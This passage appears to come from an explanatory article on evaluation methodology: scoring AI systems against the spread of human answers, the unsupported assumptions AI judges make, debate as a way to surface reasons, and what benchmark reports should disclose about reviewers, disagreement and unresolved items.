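| 62% | Right | 0.0004 | 0.2404 |
| 45% | Wrong | 0.0225 | 0.2625 |

If the answer key uses the majority's judgement, the first two systems get the same score and the third gets zero. But the third is much closer to the truth than the first, which wrongly predicted that almost everyone agrees.

The last column shows that this doesn't require dozens of answers per item. If q is the prediction, p is the true share, and y is 1 when a randomly chosen person prefers A and 0 when they don't, then

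average of (q − y)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the same for every system, so one answer per item is enough to rank the systems correctly if there are many items. If the developer also wants to know how divided people are on a particular item, they need about 50 people to estimate the share who give each answer to within 14 percentage points.

A distribution of people's answers isn't suitable for evaluating questions of fact. If 40% of drivers think it is safe to pour boiling water on cold glass, a system shouldn't get credit for being 40% sure that it is.

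AI judges may give a definite answer when the available information doesn't support one, even if they aren't forced to choose. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions that the available information couldn't settle. Some questions gave a person's ranking of individual items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer when neither was better item by item. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if it contained one item and the other contained 20. A panel of these four would be almost unanimous on these questions, but only because they all make the same unsupported assumption.

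Offering "not enough information" as an option made the models express uncertainty more often, but one of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also chose it on some questions that had an answer. A developer who adds this option should test the judges on questions with and without an answer.

Debate may be more useful here for collecting reasons than for reaching a verdict. In *Democratic ICAI*, AI models with different personas debate why someone might have preferred one piece of creative writing to another. The paper reports that these debates revealed more of the considerations behind people's preferences than a single explanation did. Real people would still have to confirm that those considerations were theirs.

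### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can't interpret a score without knowing how the developer produced the reference answers. The report should state how many rounds the judges completed, who they were, and what they saw between rounds. The experiments on group feedback found that seeing a vote count, reading someone's reasons and talking face to face can affect people differently. If the instructions or definitions changed, the report should include both versions.

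It should also say which items went through each step. For example, *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, reports that 394 of its 406 final tasks have feedback from human experts and the other 12 had only an AI review. It also states that later changes to the tasks and rubrics don't count as a new round of human review. Without that statement, readers might assume that experts had approved the final wording.

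The developer should publish each judge's first and final answers together with the discussions, as Schaekermann and colleagues did. Other researchers can then score a system against both the first and final answer keys and see whether its rank changes. For AI panels, they can also compare the debate's result with a vote on the first answers, without collecting new ones.

The amount of disagreement is harder to summarise, because different measures can give very different impressions. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95 of 100 criteria and give the same verdict on 92. Their raw agreement is 92%, but kappa is only 0.16, because two people who approve nearly everything would agree about 90% of the time by chance. *MTBBench* (2025), a benchmark on cancer care, reports several measures for the same expert reviews, ranging from 0.79 to 0.94. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching,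 reports that experts rated its criteria highly on average but agreed only weakly with one another. Reporting only the high ratings would have made the criteria look more settled than they were.

Finally, the developer should report how it handled items that the judges couldn't settle. Suppose 8 of 100 items remain unresolved and a system gets 80 of the other 92 right. If the developer drops the unresolved items, the score is 87%. If the developer keeps them and forces a verdict on each, the score could be from 80% to 88%. Dropping them may also make the test easier, since people tend to disagree most about hard cases. The developer should therefore give the number of dropped items next to the score.
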